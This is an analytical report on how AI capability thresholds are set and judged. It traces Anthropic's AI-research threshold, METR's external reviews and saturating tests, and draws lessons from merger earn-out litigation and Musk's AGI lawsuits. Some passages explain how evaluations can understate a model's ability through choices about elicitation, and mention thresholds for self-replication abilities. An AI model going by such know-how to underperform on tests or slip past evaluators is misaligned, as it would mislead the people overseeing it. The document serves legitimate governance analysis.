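Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

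### The tests Anthropic started with

Anthropic's threshold for AI research resembles a finding of AGI because it depends on whether AI can do the jobs of the people who build it.

The 2023 policy named placeholder tasks in advance for testing whether a model could act autonomously. Anthropic soon replaced them with tasks it thought were better. Anthropic (2026) writes in its history of the policy that the rules could be read as requiring a formal amendment first.

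In October 2024, Anthropic revised its safety policy and stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. Its staff would instead have to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company argued that such tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one first. The revision also added the first threshold for AI research.

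Anthropic split that threshold in two in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It would reach the higher level if it helped compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Crossing a threshold could be expensive, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from that period allowed the company to deploy such a model only after putting the required safeguards in place.

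Anthropic still ran tests with pass marks, but it used the results as evidence, not as triggers. In one test, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. The pass mark was a fourfold speed-up, which the system card, or published test report, for Claude Opus 4 equated with four to eight hours of an expert's work. Opus 4 reached about threefold in May 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, the unreleased Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times the original speed by April 2026, which is 13 times the pass mark.

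Anthropic reasonably did not treat a pass as proof that a model had crossed the threshold, because making code run faster is a small part of a researcher's job. A model that fails such a test almost certainly can't replace a researcher, but a pass doesn't settle whether it can. Anthropic could therefore learn little from the test once new models were passing easily.

### A survey of 16 employees

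In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software around it. None of them thought so, and Anthropic found that the model had not crossed the threshold. It acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took judgements "more subjective than we would like".

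METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that models scored too high on most of the tests for the results to distinguish one model from the next, and that the report's conclusion rested mainly on the survey. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, and criticised the survey's size, the framing of its questions and the coarseness of the answers.

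The small sample matters even if Anthropic chose the 16 researchers at random. If one in six of its researchers believed that the model could replace an entry-level colleague, a survey of 16 would still have about a one-in-20 chance of including none of them. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower.

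The survey had some value because Anthropic's staff use the models on real research every day, which is more relevant to the question than any short coding test. But it had no pass mark. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that four yeses out of 16 would count as crossing the threshold, the survey would have been a kind of prespecified test, and critics could have argued about the number four before anyone knew the result.

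### How the threshold changed in 2026

Two weeks after its finding on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The old version committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not firmly commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't. The company's reason was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

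Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change in a personal capacity. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. GovAI thought that, on balance, being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice.

In the cut-off model, cheaper duties also make honest findings easier, which is another argument for the rewrite. Suppose a company gains nothing from a finding and faces an expected penalty of 1 for wrongly reporting a crossing and 4 for wrongly denying one. If a finding brings duties that cost 5, the cut-off is 120 percent, so the company never reports a crossing. If the duties cost 1, the cut-off falls to 40 percent. With the cheaper duties, the public gets more honest information about the AI model but less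 protection from it.

The February text described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic said it meant the pace of progress.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on that figure. Taken literally, it would mean that the company would be just as happy if it had no AI at all but every technical employee worked four times as many hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the eightfold rise in the company's measured code output as "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

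Anthropic had a good case for interpreting the threshold as a measure of model progress rather than researchers' productivity. Its 2025 policy had also measured model progress, and doubling researchers' output doesn't double progress if computing power is the bottleneck. The company found that Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend but attributed them to causes other than AI-assisted research. If the threshold had measured productivity, however, a fourfold gain would have easily met it.

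Another revision took effect on 8 July. The threshold now requires either models that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the overall rate of progress. The lower level in 2025 had required only the replacement of an entry-level researcher. If progress without AI would have fallen to half its old pace, and AI restored it to the old pace, Anthropic would not count that doubling as crossing the threshold, because nothing suggests that progress will keep accelerating. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

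The company published each of these changes and gave sensible reasons for them. But it was changing the thresholds while its models were getting close to them, which a partner in a contract would hardly have allowed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, the company will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss.

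### Just under two

By August 2026 Anthropic was very close to the figure it had chosen. Its public Risk Report stated that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

METR saw a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in that version was just below two, with the caveat that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". A yes-or-no threshold can depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2, even though that difference is far smaller than the error in any estimate of this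 kind.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By then METR had finished a much deeper investigation, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, without payment, conducting about fifteen staff interviews and studying internal data.

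They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

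How close METR's estimate of 1.9 is to the threshold depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy requires progress to be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, and also double the rate the company would now expect without AI. The estimate almost meets the first condition. For the second, if AI supplied 80 percent of the extra speed, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. If AI's share stayed at 80 percent, overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to meet the threshold.

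This favours Anthropic, but the policy is too unclear to settle the matter. It separately requires that AI could plausibly account for much of the doubling, a condition that would add very little if the comparison had already ruled out every other cause.

Anthropic used different language with investors. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic could be liable to investors for leaving an important fact out of the share-offering document, so silence was riskier there than in a Risk Report. Fast progress also appeals to investors, so Anthropic had something to gain by mentioning it.

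In September, Anthropic assessed the risk from Mythos 5.1 as low because the model remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers. In November, days after METR's assessment, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the company's findings on biological weapons but disputed its decision on this threshold. He called such decisions "ultimately" a "function of vibes", although he thought most of them turned out well.

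### A score for AGI

Anthropic had difficulty partly because it had no agreed measure of a researcher's ability. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors published in October 2025, proposes a measure for AGI. Its standard is a well-educated adult, and its list of abilities comes from a theory that psychologists developed from decades of human testing.

The ten areas are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, so a system that fully meets the standard scores 100. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. A person who learns a colleague's preferences on Monday still knows them on Friday, but a person or a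 piece of software had to give these models the same information again.

If a contract named this list and a pass mark, two people applying it would disagree much less than two people applying OpenAI's charter. But the score depends on the choice to weight all ten areas equally. If storing long-term memories counted for 30 points and the other nine areas shared the remaining 70, GPT-5 would score 44 instead of 57. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that the total can mislead, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would still be badly impaired.

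Like Legg's minimal AGI, the score measures something different from the charter, which is about paid work. A system could score 85 and still do most office jobs by using software to make up for its weak memory.

A company could manipulate its score to miss or reach the pass mark. If a finding of AGI would bring duties and the contract required all 100 points, the company could avoid the finding by leaving one ability undeveloped. If the finding would bring money, the company could add a searchable file of notes and call that long-term memory. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such workarounds "capability contortions", and a contract would have to state whether they count.

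### How fixed tests go wrong

Companies can train to a test without cheating. If a contract names a test of tax problems, the company can buy thousands of similar problems for training, and the model may get better at them without improving at the rest of an accountant's job. Hendrycks and his co-authors reduce this danger by describing kinds of task instead of one fixed set of questions. An outside examiner could write new questions after the company had finished training. The parties would then need to agree that the new questions were as hard as the old ones.

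The company can also choose how hard it tries to bring out a model's ability, a process researchers call *elicitation*. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30 percent of attempts. If the company keeps the best of ten independent attempts, the model will succeed 97 percent of the time. A company that wants a low score can allow only one attempt. A company can also understate a model's ability without any bad intent. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its safety tests had left out basic techniques, including repeated attempts and asking the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating the models was low. A test fixed in advance therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget as well as the questions.

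Saturation is harder to prevent, because more difficult tests are expensive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also "getting harder to measure". If a test has 20 tasks that each take an expert a month, having three experts attempt each one to establish what a human can do takes five person-years of paid work. A new model may pass the test before the experts have finished.

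Thresholds fixed in advance can also become outdated. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model that showed certain abilities to survive and copy itself without human help. A year later the company concluded that those abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not need such strong safeguards, and it made the threshold a "checkpoint" for further testing. Similarly, a lawyer drafting an AGI clause in 2019 might well have chosen the bar exam as a test. GPT-4 passed a version of that exam in 2023, and few people thought this made the model AGI.

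The parties to a contract can't foresee every way a test will fail, but they can decide in advance who benefits when it does. When Anthropic's tests saturated, the threshold counted as uncrossed unless the company decided otherwise. A contract could reverse this default, so that passing the test triggers the company's duty unless an outside panel agrees that the test was too easy. A company that feared a false alarm would then have a strong reason to write better tests early. If passing would instead free the company from a duty, the pass should count only once the panel confirms it.

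### Evaluators with desks and badges

A company's own report on its product is a weak substitute for an outside check. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 forms that companies filled in about AI systems for sale to American local governments. Vendors often treated the forms as marketing, and many answers lacked the detail that officials needed to assess the systems. The forms were more useful as a starting point for questions. Safety reports from the leading AI companies contain much more detail, but those companies also choose what to include.

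In September 2026, Amodei promised evaluators employee-level access, including desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Altman said a day later that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

Reviewers' right to publish varies a lot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that predated the announcement. They saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it requested only minor changes and removed nothing.

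The larger investigation gave METR far more access. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose when redactions affected them. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. That danger is real, but a company could also cite it to hide embarrassing results. METR saw the evidence and could describe much of it in general terms, so it could tell readers whether the redactions mattered, but readers can't check its reasoning for themselves.

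Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them, so a dispute at OpenAI is relevant here. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

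The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with them. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it ought to know. Without the messages, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. Either way, other employees who are unsure what they may tell METR will probably tell it less, and METR won't know what it has missed. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by writing down what staff may share with evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

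### What governments can check

Governments could demand answers that evaluators can only request, but so far they have limited powers over unreleased models. The Next Web reports that after the voluntary American review of Astra, Brockman told reporters the government had asked for no changes. Because the scheme doesn't clear models for release, OpenAI can't present the result as official approval, let alone as a finding about AGI.

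The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access to the model, and fine a company that refuses. But these powers begin when a company puts a model on the market, and it can use the model for its own research for months before then, or never sell it. Anthropic's AI-research threshold is mainly about that internal use. By the time the Commission could examine a model, the company might already have used it to help build the next one.

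## Milestone payments and exit clauses in company mergers

A company that buys another often promises to pay more if a condition is met later, and then controls whether it is met. Courts have ruled on many of the resulting disputes, so merger cases are good evidence of how a party behaves when meeting a condition will cost it money.

An *earn-out* is part of a merger price that the buyer pays only if the acquired business later reaches a milestone. It helps when the two sides disagree about what the business is worth. If the seller thinks it is worth $100 million and the buyer thinks $60 million, the buyer can pay $60 million now and another $40 million if a new product wins approval by a deadline. The seller then gives up control of the business and risks losing the later payment, as the Delaware judge Lori Will notes in her 2024 trial ruling in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*.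 Another judge on her court, J. Travis Laster, wrote in 2009 that an earn-out often turns a disagreement over price into "tomorrow's litigation over the outcome" (quoted in Mondaq's *Earnout Burnout*).

Once the buyer owns the business, it may gain by missing the milestone. Suppose approval on time would earn the buyer $15 million more than approval just after the deadline. Missing the deadline saves the $40 million payment, so the buyer comes out $25 million ahead. An AI company that owes money or duties once it reaches AGI has the same incentive, and if it certifies its own milestone, it also decides whether the milestone has been reached.

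### Johnson & Johnson and the surgical robot

In February 2019, Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris Health, a start-up that made surgical robots. It paid $3.4 billion up front and promised up to $2.35 billion more for meeting ten milestones. Two depended on sales and eight on clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The largest clearance payment was $400 million, due if Auris's iPlatform robot was cleared for two kinds of abdominal surgery by the end of 2021.

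J&J was already developing a competing robot, Verb, so Auris insisted on protection. J&J had to put as much effort into the clearances as it would for a "priority" device of its own. The contract also barred J&J from acting with the intent to avoid a payment and from considering the cost of a payment in its business decisions.

Within days of closing the deal, J&J began a contest between the two robots, called Project Manhattan. More than 80 Auris employees stopped working towards the milestones to prepare a months-old prototype for seven demanding operations. iPlatform won, but J&J then combined it with Verb and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the project. An internal forecast put the resulting delay at a year.

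*Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling on appeal, says that J&J's chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined robot was valued at less than the two separate ones. The finance chief replied that the valuation improved "when you consider what will also happen with" the contingent payment. Gorsky approved the combination. In April 2020, J&J wrote the value of the milestones down to zero and recorded a gain of about $984 million. It abandoned iPlatform the following year and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

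J&J had a commercial argument for some of this. One executive worried that the Auris team cared more about quick clearance than about "a great product with commercial viability". J&J also blamed technical faults in iPlatform, but Will found that the faults were expected and solvable, and that J&J came up with this explanation only after the sellers sued.

She awarded the sellers more than $1 billion, including interest. To work out the damages, she averaged the odds of success that each side had estimated before the deal.

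| Milestone | Full payment | Estimated odds | Damages at trial | Damages after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First iPlatform clearance | $400 million | 75% | $300 million | None |
| Five later clearances | $750 million in total | 80% each | $600 million | $600 million |
| Lung treatment with Auris's other robot, Monarch | $100 million | 85% | $61 million, after discounting for the wait | $61 million |

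The last award was for fraud. Gorsky had told Auris's founder that the Monarch milestone was so certain that J&J regarded the money as effectively paid up front. J&J already knew that a patient had died in a study of the catheter involved and that the FDA was investigating.

The sellers lost the first award because of the contract's wording. Every clearance milestone named the FDA's 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to ones already on the market. After the deal closed, the FDA stopped accepting first-generation surgical robots through that route and offered a different one. Will had treated the two routes as equivalent. The Supreme Court reversed her on this point because the parties could have foreseen the change and provided for it. The ruling left the later milestones in place because approval by the new route would have made iPlatform eligible for 510(k) clearance for further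 operations.

With interest, the final judgment in January 2026 came to about $811 million, which the sellers' law firm, Selendy Gay (2026), calls the largest earn-out award in Delaware's history. It was less than the $1.15 billion J&J would have owed for meeting all six milestones in the first two rows.

### Bristol-Myers Squibb and a 36-day miss

When the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb bought its competitor Celgene for $80.3 billion in 2019, it gave Celgene's shareholders a tradable right to another $9 per share. The payment was due only if Bristol-Myers won FDA approval for three drugs on time. Claims Journal (2024) gives the deadlines as 31 December 2020 for Breyanzi and ozanimod, and 31 March 2021 for ide-cel. Missing any one deadline cancelled the whole payment, which was worth about $6.7 billion according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout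 Suit* (2025).

The FDA approved Breyanzi, a blood cancer treatment, on 5 February 2021, 36 days late. By then the agreement had ended automatically, as BioWorld reported. The holders accuse Bristol-Myers of deliberately slowing the approval. Pandemic travel restrictions had delayed an FDA inspection of a contractor's factory, which gave the company a possible innocent explanation.

No court has decided which account is right. UMB Bank, the trustee for the holders, sued in June 2021. Three years later, a judge dismissed the case because the holders had not appointed UMB properly. *It's BMS vs. Celgene investors once more* (Dunleavy, 2026) reports that the Second Circuit overturned that dismissal on 13 August 2026, in *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026). By then, more than five years after the deadline, the parties had spent much of their time arguing about who was allowed to sue.

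The all-or-nothing deadline gave Bristol-Myers a strong incentive to be late, whether or not the company acted on that incentive. If Breyanzi would have earned $1 billion a year in profit, a 36-day delay would have cost about $100 million and saved $6.7 billion. A payment that shrank gradually would have removed most of this incentive. At that rate of profit, each day of delay would have cost about $2.7 million, so if the payment had fallen by $2 million a day, the company would have lost money by waiting. An AGI payment with a fixed expiry date could shrink in the same way.

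### How often earn-outs pay

SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents sellers after mergers, finds that earn-outs pay about 21 cents of every possible dollar and that at least 28 percent lead to a dispute. About 59 percent of the deals paid something, and in 17 percent of those the parties renegotiated to avoid a lawsuit. Sellers of biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies received 19 cents on the dollar, according to SRS Acquiom's *2025 Claims Info Sheet* (2025).

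Deal size seems to matter too. SRS Acquiom's *2026 M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) looks at deals that paid at least part of the earn-out. Sellers received 67 cents on the dollar when the upfront price was above $50 million and a median of 43 cents in smaller deals. Sellers in bigger deals may have better lawyers or more mature businesses.

These figures can't show how often buyers miss milestones on purpose. Sellers tend to be optimistic, and a buyer may agree to an ambitious target because it doubts the business will reach it. The data also cover only private-company deals that SRS Acquiom handled, and its *2024 Claims Insights Report* (2024) warns that its classification of disputes is often subjective. Still, a partner negotiating an AGI milestone should probably value the promised payment well below its full amount.

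### Akorn and the buyer who wanted to leave

Buyers can also gain by declaring that a condition *has* been met. Most merger contracts let the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a *material adverse effect*, meaning serious and lasting harm, before the deal closes. A buyer who regrets the price therefore has a reason to conclude that such harm has occurred, much as OpenAI had a reason to conclude that it had reached AGI while that finding could end Microsoft's licence.

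In April 2017, the German healthcare company Fresenius Kabi agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $4.3 billion. Akorn's results soon fell far below the forecast it had reaffirmed on the day of signing. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling, Fresenius's managers suspected a material adverse effect by September, but the company's lawyers weren't sure they could meet the "high burden" of proving one. Anonymous letters then alleged serious problems at Akorn. Fresenius used its contractual right to information to investigate and found that Akorn's laboratory data were unreliable. It cancelled the deal in April 2018.

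Akorn sued to force the sale through, but Fresenius had to prove that it was entitled to end the deal. Laster ruled for Fresenius that October, after an expedited trial. Skadden's *Analyzing Akorn* (2018) notes that this was the first time the Court of Chancery had found a material adverse effect after a trial. Akorn had also made inaccurate statements in the contract and broken promises about how it would run the business.

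Fresenius won because the evidence of harm didn't depend on its own opinion. *Delaware Chancery Court Finds Material Adverse Effect* (Rabbitt-Tomita, Deyong and Hodgson, 2018) explains that the court distinguished the case from buyer's remorse. Akorn's decline was sudden and specific to Akorn, and the letters had led to proof of widespread regulatory violations. Laster put the cost of the regulatory problems at about $900 million, roughly a fifth of the price. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the result in December.

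### Requiring effort and good faith

The court could enforce J&J's promise of effort partly because it could compare J&J's work on iPlatform with its work on Velys, its own orthopaedic robot. J&J had given the Velys team tight schedules and cash bonuses for fast clearance, and it treated iPlatform much worse. An AGI clause could likewise require a company to assess each new model for AGI with the same staff and computing power that it devotes to a major product launch. The duty should cover only assessment, because a company that had to build AGI quickly might cut safety testing.

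An effort standard works less well for AGI because no regulator certifies that a model is AGI. J&J and Bristol-Myers could not dispute that the deadlines had passed without the required FDA approvals, so the courts only had to decide why. An AI company could test its model diligently and still conclude that the model falls short of "most economically valuable work". The court would then have to decide what that phrase means before judging whether the company had kept its promise. A duty based on profits would at least give the court audited accounts to use as evidence.

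Delaware law also limits how a party may use its discretion. LeGrow cites an older case in which the court required an underwriter to be honest and fair even though the contract let it cancel a purchase in its "absolute judgment". If the same law governed an AGI clause, a board with sole power to declare AGI probably couldn't do so without believing AGI had been achieved. If the board had sincerely convinced itself, its declaration would be much harder to challenge.

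The parties also cannot rely on a court to update an outdated clause. The Auris sellers lost $300 million because their contract named one FDA route and no replacement. In an earlier case that LeGrow discusses, a promise not to compete in "Cellular Service" did not cover a type of mobile phone licence that regulators created later. If an AGI clause names a benchmark and its publisher withdraws it, the partner could lose its rights in the same way. The contract should therefore name a successor test, or a person who will choose one.

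### Proving the motive from internal documents

The Auris parties exchanged more than 1.5 million documents, and the finance chief's remark was among the most damaging. The equivalent in a dispute over AGI would be a message in which an executive worries about the cost of declaring AGI. If the contract, like J&J's, forbade the company to take that cost into account, the message would be evidence of a breach even if the company also had good technical reasons for its decision.

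But proving a bad motive doesn't guarantee damages. Will found that J&J had improperly considered the savings when it combined the robots, but she awarded nothing for the two sales milestones because the sellers hadn't shown that this caused J&J to miss them. Similarly, a partner who proved that an AI company wanted to avoid a finding of AGI would also have to show that an honest assessment would probably have led to one.

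Secrecy is likely to be a bigger obstacle before a lawsuit than during it, since judges can order a company to hand over confidential evidence and can seal it from the public. Before suing, a partner has to suspect that something is wrong. Auris's founder and a colleague worked at J&J after the merger and passed information to the sellers' representatives, and J&J had to send quarterly written updates on the milestones. A partner in an AGI contract could ask for similar reports. Members of the public who would benefit from a company's pledge usually have neither reports nor contacts inside the company. After the Auris ruling, executives may also be more careful about what they write down.

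### Who has to prove it

Under the rule in *Akorn*, a company that declared AGI to escape a contract would have to prove that its system qualified. This would have helped Microsoft under its old clause, because Microsoft could challenge a finding of AGI only by suing, and the party that sues normally has to prove its case.

Under that clause, the cut-off model predicts that OpenAI would declare AGI once the chance of having achieved it reached 20 percent. If the burden of proof doubled the chance of a successful challenge to a wrong declaration, the expected penalty would also double, raising the cut-off to 60 percent. Some correct declarations would also fail, particularly if the definition of AGI was vague.

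The same rule could make it safer for a company to stay silent about reaching AGI. If the company has pledged to take on duties once it reaches AGI, it isn't invoking an exit, so an outsider would normally have to prove that AGI exists without access to the best evidence. The contract could instead require the company to prove that its system is not AGI. To prevent frivolous claims, the outsider might first have to present public evidence, such as the system's score on an agreed test.

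### Damages for a lost chance

Will's method is attractive for AGI milestones because it lets a court award damages without deciding what would have happened. Suppose a company owes a partner $10 billion if it reaches AGI by 2030, but breaks its promise to assess its models honestly. If the company had put the odds at 30 percent when it signed and the partner had put them at 10 percent, the court would average the two to 20 percent and award $2 billion.

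But using the odds from the day of signing could make a later breach very cheap. If both sides thought in 2019 that the chance of AGI was 5 percent, the damages would be only $500 million. If the company later had a system with a 90 percent chance of qualifying, it could save $8.5 billion on average by breaking its promise. The contract should require the court to use the odds at the time of the breach, which would make the damages $9 billion.

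Those odds would be difficult to estimate. J&J could cite approval rates of 84 to 86 percent for the 510(k) route, because the FDA had ruled on many earlier devices. AGI has no such record, and a company that expected a dispute could deliberately keep its internal forecasts low. Outside forecasters could give regular estimates, but they would know less about unreleased models.

### When the ruling comes too late

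The Auris sellers sued in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and got their final judgment more than five years later. Interest can make up for much of such a delay in a dispute over money, but not in one over a licence to the best AI.

The trial ruling in *Akorn* came less than six months after the deal was cancelled, so courts can decide such disputes quickly. An AGI clause could require both sides to request an expedited trial and keep the licence in force until the ruling. Even then, an AGI case would probably take longer, because Laster could rely on financial results and established rules for laboratory data.

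## Musk's lawsuits: who may ask a court to find that AGI exists

The merger cases were disputes between the two sides of a contract. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and donated about $38 million to it, was not a party to its contract with Microsoft. On 29 February 2024 he nevertheless asked a California court to rule that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was AGI and that Microsoft therefore had no right to it. No court ruled on that request, and none has decided in any of his cases whether an AI system is AGI.

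### The 2024 complaint

Musk's *Complaint* (2024) starts from Microsoft's licence, which covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. If GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft was selling something that OpenAI had never licensed to it.

As evidence, Musk cited GPT-4's exam results. It had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test. It had also scored 77 percent on a sommelier exam. Microsoft researchers had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

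This was weak evidence under the charter's definition. According to the complaint, GPT-4 was better than humans at a wide variety of economically valuable tasks, but the definition requires outperforming them at *most* economically valuable work. The researchers' word "incomplete" supports OpenAI's case at least as much as Musk's. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* cites a Google DeepMind paper that rated ChatGPT and its main competitors at Level 1 of 5, "emerging" AGI. Musk also wanted the same ruling about Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project, though he conceded it was unclear what Q* was.

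The contract left OpenAI's board to decide whether AGI existed, so Musk had to explain why a judge should decide instead. He said that the directors who joined after Altman's firing and return in November 2023 knew too little about AI and owed their seats to Altman and Microsoft. Microsoft earned money from GPT-4 only while the model was not AGI, so he argued that the new board would have "every reason to delay ever making a finding".

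Musk claimed the opposite incentive from the one in the cut-off model, where OpenAI gained by declaring AGI early. Both incentives are possible, since directors loyal to Microsoft might have protected its licence at OpenAI's expense. But in the 2025 talks OpenAI held on to the AGI clause against Microsoft's wishes, which a board controlled by Microsoft would have been very unlikely to do.

A win might also have achieved little. Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's companies but not Microsoft, and a judgment normally binds only the parties to a case. Microsoft could have kept selling GPT-4 and argued in a separate case that it wasn't AGI.

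### What Musk stood to gain

Musk had founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023. A ruling that GPT-4 was AGI could have forced Microsoft to remove the model from its products, but OpenAI could still have licensed it to others. The complaint's other requests would have helped xAI more. Musk wanted the court to order OpenAI to make its research and technology public, which would have given every competitor the methods behind GPT-4.

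He may still have been sincere. He had warned about AGI for years, and he promised in the complaint to give any damages to charity. He may have wanted both to protect the public and to hurt a competitor. The court would have had to judge the same evidence whatever his motive.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent" and denied that the "Founding Agreement" Musk relied on had ever existed. Musk had no single signed document and pieced the agreement together from emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, under which OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek to" and "when applicable" left OpenAI a lot of room to keep GPT-4 secret.

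Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, a day before a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it.

### The federal case and the verdict

In August 2024 Musk sued again, in federal court, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant. LawInc's *Musk vs. Altman* lists AGI among the stakes of the new case. By January 2026, however, none of the claims that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was preparing for trial required a finding about AGI. They concerned whether OpenAI had misused Musk's donations and misled him, and whether Microsoft had helped. OpenAI and Microsoft had also rewritten their contract by then, so Microsoft would keep its right to use OpenAI's models even after AGI.

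For two years the parties argued over whether Musk had *standing*, the legal right to bring a particular dispute before a court. His standing depended on whether his donations had created a charitable trust, an arrangement in which the recipient must use a gift for a stated charitable purpose. In March 2025 the judge refused to halt OpenAI's reorganisation but said that if a trust existed, the balance "would certainly tip" towards Musk. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, was doubtful, telling Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't stop a nonprofit from converting.

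The judge's January 2026 order, which FindLaw reproduces, explains why she let Musk continue his suit. California once allowed only its attorney general to enforce a charitable trust. In 1964 the state's Supreme Court also allowed people with a "special interest", such as trustees, to sue. In 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship it had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles. OpenAI objected that Musk had given through intermediaries, including funds that told him he would no longer control the money. The judge replied that accepting this argument would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

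Musk had standing to sue over the conditions he said he had attached to his gifts, that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. This didn't give him a general right to challenge the board's judgement about AGI. A donor who wanted that right could ask for it in writing, for example by giving $50 million on condition that the nonprofit publish a reasoned finding about AGI every year.

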